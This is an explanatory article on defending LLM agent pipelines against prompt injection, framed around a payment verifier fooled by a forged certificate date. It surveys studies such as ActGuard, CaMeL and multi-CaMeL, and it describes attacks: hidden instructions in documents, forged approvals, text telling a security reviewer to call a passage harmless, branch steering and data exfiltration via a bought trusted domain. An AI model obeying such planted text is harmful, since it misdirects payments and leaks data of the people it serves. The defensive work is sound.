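Two of the 26 models failed when they had no trusted reference, each in a different situation, and none failed when they had one. This is expected, but a difference between one failure and none could easily be chance. The fake page also contained a hidden instruction to treat it as authoritative, along with invented trust ratings, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of false content. It does show that more material doesn't always help, since GPT-5.4 failed only when it had other web pages to read.

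### Influence that leaves no words behind

Evidence can also mislead by being one-sided, even if nobody made it up. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, October 2026) examines what happens when one agent reads one-sided evidence and passes its judgment on. The study used 32 campaigns in Taiwan to recall an official (remove them from office early by a vote).

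Three agents judged each case in turn, on a scale from −1 (against the recall) to +1 (for it). All of them read the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The second and third agents also received the previous agent's stance, its confidence and a short written reason. In some runs the first agent also read ten genuine public comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. Hsu and colleagues compared these runs with matching runs in which no agent saw the comments:

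| Agent | Saw the comments | Shift towards recall |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | +0.171 |
| Second | No | +0.105 |
| Third | No | +0.078 |

The first shift was about half a step on the seven-point scale. The third agent still showed a shift, 54% smaller than the first, although neither later agent had seen any of the comments.

Withholding the comments explains only part of that reduction. When all three agents could read them, the average shift for the second and third was about +0.12, compared with +0.09 when only the first could. The shift shrank even when every agent could read the comments, apparently because each agent went back to the official evidence and partly corrected the judgment it had received.

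The written reasons in the messages became more negative in tone but rarely repeated the comments' arguments. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, classified only 4.9% of the reasons as restating a claim from the comments. The other 95.1% came with an average shift of +0.147.

Even so, much of the influence came from the written reasons. When the agents passed on only their stance and confidence, the later agents' average drift from their own reading of the evidence fell from +0.097 to +0.021. This supports restricting messages to a few fixed fields, but only when the receiver has evidence of its own. The manufacturer's payment component has none, so the single word "supported" is enough for a forgery to have its full effect on it.

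The study covers one political topic, three models and chains of only three agents, and nobody revised the comments to make them more effective. Whether to recall an official has no correct answer, so the shifts measure influence rather than error. The shifts may be larger or smaller for a question of fact, such as an expiry date.

A security check that reads only the messages between components can find an injected command that one agent copies to the next. In these chains, it would have found no command and hardly any copied claims, just a plausible reason based on official sources. Hsu and colleagues could see the comments' influence only because they had run the same chain without them.

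The manufacturer could make a similar comparison by running the verifier with and without optional material, such as the supplier's covering letter, and referring the request to a person if the verdict changes. It can't leave out the certificate, so the comparison wouldn't expose the forged date. Provenance tracking would help more with that, because a policy check could then refuse a payment supported only by the supplier's own documents.

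## What happens after the check, and what protects the system when it misses

The pipeline needs a way to handle certificates that the security check flags, and protection against injections that the check misses.

### Five responses to a flag

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, lists the usual responses to a suspected injection: log the attempt, reject or sanitise the input, and alert an operator. It counts false alarms as a cost to usability. The manufacturer has at least five options:

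| Response | What the pipeline does with the certificate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Returns it and makes no payment | An honest supplier goes unpaid |
| Remove the suspect text | Sends the rest to the verifier | The deleted text may have been evidence |
| Quarantine | Stores it where no component can read it until more evidence arrives | Delay |
| Send to a person | Asks an employee to decide | Staff time, and people approve too readily |
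| Continue with less authority | Accepts the verdict but only prepares the payment, or pays only small sums | Small losses, and more rules to maintain |

Rejection is the simplest option, but when injections are rare, most of the rejected certificates will be clean. It also gives an attacker an easy way to block legitimate work. A competitor who handled the supplier's certificate could add a crude injection that the check is certain to find. Quarantine has the same weakness, but it only delays the work. The manufacturer can limit the damage by rejecting the file without suspending the supplier's account, and by requesting a fresh copy from the certification body.

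Removing the suspect text lets the request proceed but changes what the verifier judges. Suppose a certificate includes an instruction to disregard it if the factory has moved. This is a genuine condition that looks like an injection, and deleting it could make an invalid certificate look valid. Removal also hides any attempt to manipulate the payment, so the pipeline should keep the original file and record what it deleted.

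Sending the certificate to a person works only if the person examines it. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) relays an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 paid developers who were using its coding assistant. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic alternative would have blocked 89% of these commands, though it has an interest in that comparison. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Comparing the certificate's expiry date with the registry's is easier than reviewing one command after another, so the manufacturer should show the employee both dates and not just an "approve" button.

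Continuing with less authority is often the best compromise when false alarms are common. An honest supplier's payment is ready to send once someone confirms the date, and an attacker who planted text to cause a rejection gains little. But this approach requires a component that can enforce the reduced authority whatever the models output.

### Forged approvals in a four-agent pipeline

Safin and colleagues tested such a component, and also measured how much legitimate work a planted text can block. Their pipeline had four parts:

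1. The supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to the other parts in a fixed order.
2. The researcher, a language model, retrieves a document and summarises it.
3. The validator, also a language model, approves or refuses the task. It is this pipeline's verifier.
4. The executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records.

The executor can require both a signed, single-use token for the particular task and approval from a policy check before it acts.

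Safin and colleagues ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks with three random seeds, for 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials in each condition. In one attack, the retrieved document contained a forged claim that the task already had approval. In the other, they replaced the validator with code that approved everything and signed the approvals with the real key. They also tested an observer, an extra call to the same model that removes forged approvals from the researcher's summary before the validator reads it.

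| Attack | Token and policy check | Observer | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | On | Off | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval | On | On | 0% | 7.4% |
| Validator replaced | Off | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | Off | 0% | 0% |

The forged approval failed to get a single unsafe task carried out, even with no protection at the executor. But the validator treated the claim as suspicious and blocked about half of the safe tasks, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the work. (The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% isn't an effect of the protection, which can only refuse tasks that the validator has approved. The validator's answers varied a good deal between runs.)

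The observer reduced the number of safe tasks blocked from 53 to 8 out of 108. However, the validator also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), up from none, and the policy check stopped all three. Safin and colleagues think the obvious forgery had made the validator treat almost everything as suspect. Once the observer removed it, the validator judged more tasks on their merits and was sometimes wrong. This is a good argument against relying on removal alone, because the removed text had also served as a warning.

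When Safin and colleagues replaced the validator, every unsafe task went through without protection and none did with it. In a further test with one seed, the protection's policy check alone stopped every unsafe task, while its signed token alone stopped none because the attacker held the signing key.

These zeros don't show that an injection could take over a validator so completely, because Safin and colleagues built the compromise into the test. In the main runs, the policy also copied the labels used to score the tasks, so it was bound to stop every unsafe task if the code worked. They repeated the attacks with a hand-written policy that received only the proposed action and the resources it would use. It also stopped every unsafe task, but the same team had written both the policy and the tasks.

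In all 60 tasks, the action and its resources were enough to tell whether it was safe. They would not be enough for the manufacturer. Paying on an expired certificate involves the same action, supplier and amount as paying on a valid one, so a policy of this kind would allow both.

### What a policy check can decide

An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an example policy for an agent that approves invoices. The agent may approve at most $50,000, only for vendors in an approved registry, and needs a person's agreement above $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, code discards the action and notifies someone. The code checks only the proposed action, so it blocks the payment whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injection.

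According to the article, the check must be code rather than another model, because an injection could mislead that model too. Code can't interpret a request written in prose, so the proposed action must arrive in a structured form, such as a vendor and an amount. A model may extract the amount from an email, but code should compare it with the balance in the company's own records, not with the contents of the email.

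A policy can also go out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, in which an injection in a web form caused an agent to send customer data to an outside server. According to the article, the server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, but it had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. The policy worked as written, so it allowed the transfer.

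For payments, fixed rules can limit the amount, the account and the number of attempts, which makes the worst outcome much less serious. But a rule that checks whether the certificate is valid needs the expiry date from a trustworthy source.

### ActGuard: auditing the text behind an action

Instead of judging every passage in advance, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, wait until an agent proposes an action and then look for the text that caused it:

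1. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools that it is likely to need next.
2. Before the next action, code compares the tool the agent has chosen with that prediction.
3. If the tool is unexpected, the system looks for passages that made the agent choose it. If the tool is expected, the system looks for the passages that supplied its arguments, such as an address or an account number.
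4. A verifier receives the user's request, the proposed action and the suspect passages, and decides which passages contain injections.
5. The system masks only those passages, and the agent chooses its action again. The new action goes through the same audit.

For an unexpected tool, the system gives each passage s a score:

Δ(s) = [ℓ(f) − ℓ₋ₛ(f)] − [ℓ(f₀) − ℓ₋ₛ(f₀)]

Here f is the tool the agent chose and f₀ is the most likely of the predicted tools. ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in a tool's name, and ℓ₋ₛ is the same quantity with passage s masked. Suppose masking a passage lowers the chosen tool's value from −0.2 to −3.0 and raises the predicted tool's from −2.0 to −0.3. The score is then 2.8 + 1.7 = 4.5. Any passage with a positive score goes to the verifier.

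Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent sometimes has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results included:

| Defence | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.67% | 35.36% | 51.07% |
| PIGuard, removing what it flags | 16.67% | 3.21% | 1.43% |
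| ActGuard | 48.33% | 47.50% | 2.14% |

Removing everything that a detector flagged stopped slightly more attacks than ActGuard did, but left the agent almost useless. ActGuard kept the agent working, though the agent sometimes completed fewer tasks. With the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 5.36% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 60%. Tasks took about 106 seconds on average with ActGuard, compared with 54 without a defence.

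When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-mini as the verifier, it caught about as many injections, but almost a third of the passages it marked were clean. Completion under attack fell from 47.50% to 23.96%, which suggests how much damage removing clean passages can do.

#### Text aimed at the verifier

Because the verifier has to read the suspect passages, an attacker can address it directly. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the injection for any security reviewer to classify the passage as harmless. The attack success rate did not rise with any of the three verifiers they tried. They attribute this to ActGuard presenting the passage as material to audit, not as instructions, in a labelled field separate from the verifier's rules.

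That separation is worth copying, but it is a convention in the prompt, and the verifier still reads the whole prompt as one sequence of text. The test also used one fixed wording, which nobody revised after seeing the verifier's response, so it provides little evidence about a persistent attacker.

In another test, repeating the same injection many times didn't make the attack succeed more often, but the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks because each audit and retry used up part of a limited budget. An attacker could use this to stop work without getting past the verifier.

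Tracing an argument to its source is the more useful half of the method for a certificate. On one group of AgentDyn tasks, omitting this step raised the attack success rate from 3% to 24.5%, which suggests that many injections changed a value but not the choice of tool. The manufacturer could trace the claim's "2027" to the sentence that supplied it and ask the verifier about that sentence.

### Training models to rank instructions

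Developers also try to make the model harder to mislead by training it to follow the vendors' ranking of sources. This costs the manufacturer nothing extra per request, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the ranking.

Developers' figures for 2026 look very good. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the models ran in "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks actions it judges dangerous, so the result doesn't show how much was due to training. And if attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 72 than 720. Zero successes in 72 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

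Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The classifier let a malicious program start, and in a few runs it then blocked Claude's attempt to stop the program, which shows that a check that can refuse actions can also prevent a repair. Willison accepts that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model did not follow instructions planted on a website.

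Independent tests with fixed attacks also show a large improvement. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models without extra defences. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attackers who revised their text did far better.

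Ranking also does nothing against a false expiry date, which contains no instruction to rank.

### Marking untrusted text

A cheaper measure is to mark untrusted text so that the model can see where it came from. The best-known version, Spotlighting, adds markers to the text or encodes it. It needs no training and adds little to the cost of a request. Wang and colleagues' AgentDyn results show how unevenly it works:

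| Agent's model | Attack success rate, without and with marking | Tasks completed under attack, without and with marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% → 48.21% | 35.36% → 35.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% → 18.39% | 7.68% → 12.86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.36% → 2.14% | 67.68% → 22.68% |

With GPT-4o-mini, marking made almost no difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded more often, perhaps because the agent completed more tasks of every kind. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack success rate fell by more than half, but so did the number of tasks completed. These tasks often require the agent to act on what it reads. A related technique, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini to 34.82%.

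Marking is therefore a reasonable addition to a verifier's prompt, but it is too unreliable to depend on. Its effect on the verifier's ordinary accuracy also needs testing.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the assumption that a model will sometimes obey an injection. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful guarantees with current models, and propose restricting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

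| Pattern | How it works | What it guarantees | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Text in the results can't influence the model | It can do only what developers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | A model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any outside data | An injection can't add a tool call | It can still change what goes into the planned calls |
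| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | An injection in one document can't affect how the others are read | It can still falsify the value for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Untrusted text never reaches the model that holds authority | The extracted value can still be wrong |
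| Code, then execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | An injection can't change the program | It can still change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before later steps | Instructions in the prompt can't affect those steps directly | Later steps can't use details from the prompt |

Guaranteeing which tools an agent uses may not stop an injection from misusing them. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that organises files commits in advance to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

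Map-reduce suits the manufacturer when it has to compare certificates from several suppliers. A separate model call reads each certificate and returns only a date and a number, so a supplier can't use its own certificate to discredit a competitor's, though it can still gain by lying about itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for resumes, where an injection can make the quarantined model report more years of experience. They point out that some of these attacks achieve no more than an ordinary false document would. This is less reassuring for a payment, because the manufacturer wants to exclude forged certificates.

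### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with a program and a policy check. In the certificate example, the manufacturer asks the system to pay an invoice if the supplier's certificate is still valid. The certificate expired in 2025 and contains the hidden sentence about 2027.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the certificate. It writes a short program that reads the certificate, extracts the expiry date, compares it with today's date, and pays the invoice if the certificate is still valid.
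2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels the text of the certificate with its source (the supplier) and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the date. It follows the hidden sentence and returns 2027.
4. The interpreter stores the date with the supplier's label attached. The privileged model never sees it.
5. The comparison finds that the certificate is still valid, so the program reaches the payment.
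6. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter gives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels to a policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the policy is itself a function in code, and it returns "allow" or "deny".

The injection could not make the program send money to another account or email the manufacturer's files to someone, but it may well have secured the payment. The amount and account come from the manufacturer's own records, so a policy that checks only the arguments won't block it. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term branch steering for cases where untrusted data determines which of a program's existing paths it takes. This doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee that such data can't create a new path.

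A stricter policy could refuse any payment that depends on a value from the supplier alone. For that, the label must carry over from the date to the result of the comparison, and then to the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such systems, shows this for simpler values. In its example, an email address extracted from an untrusted message stays labelled as untrusted, so a policy can check for the label when the program tries to send something to that address.

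#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests are less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In Wang and colleagues' AgentDyn tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of three models.

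The tasks explain part of the difference. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this kind of design can't handle a task whose steps are given in untrusted data, because the privileged model has to write the program before that data is read. One example would be a request to follow the renewal procedure in a supplier's letter, and AgentDyn contains similar tasks. But the score was exactly zero, so the setup probably contributed too. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well, because the privileged model must write code to handle outputs it hasn't seen.

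Checking a certificate is a fixed procedure, so the manufacturer should lose less than these averages suggest. A developer could even write the program once. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the restricted version of Python used for CaMeL's programs is hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language designed for security.

#### CaMeL between agents

If each component runs CaMeL separately, an injection can still cross from one to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents. One read a database that contained an injection, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent emailed the summary to a colleague. The first two treated the database text as untrusted. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and so emailed the data to the attacker as well.

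Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output, so agents can pass text from the database only as a variable, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The change reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by about three more percentage points.

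### A wrong value in a valid field

None of these designs prevents a component from entering a wrong date in the correct field. In *DICE*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial model that returns typed answers, such as yes or no, to questions about structured data. They took six records for which the correct decision was to deny access, and had the component that supplied Jev's data move the expiry date forward by up to five days, trying up to five changes per record. All six denials became approvals. Jev's answers were correct for the dates it received. Validating the fields could not have revealed the changes, because the altered data had the same form as the original.

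A check that compared the extracted data with the source document stopped all six. It also rejected 3 of 36 clean inputs (about 8%), so a rejection should lead to a second look rather than a refusal. The study shows how small a change is needed, but it is tiny, its cases are synthetic, and Dong and colleagues controlled the faulty component themselves instead of compromising it with an injection.

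They also gave the decision code genuine but outdated answers, which Jev had produced before a record changed. All 12 led to wrong approvals, and an authenticity check accepted every one. Requiring each answer to match the current request stopped them all. The manufacturer's payment component should likewise accept a verdict only if it carries the identifier of the certificate and invoice in question.

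Comparing with the source is a weaker check for a certificate, because the source is the supplier's own file. The certification body's registry is a better reference, and ordinary code can fetch the expiry date from it without using a model. The code should also confirm that the certificate number belongs to this supplier, who could otherwise quote the number of someone else's valid certificate.
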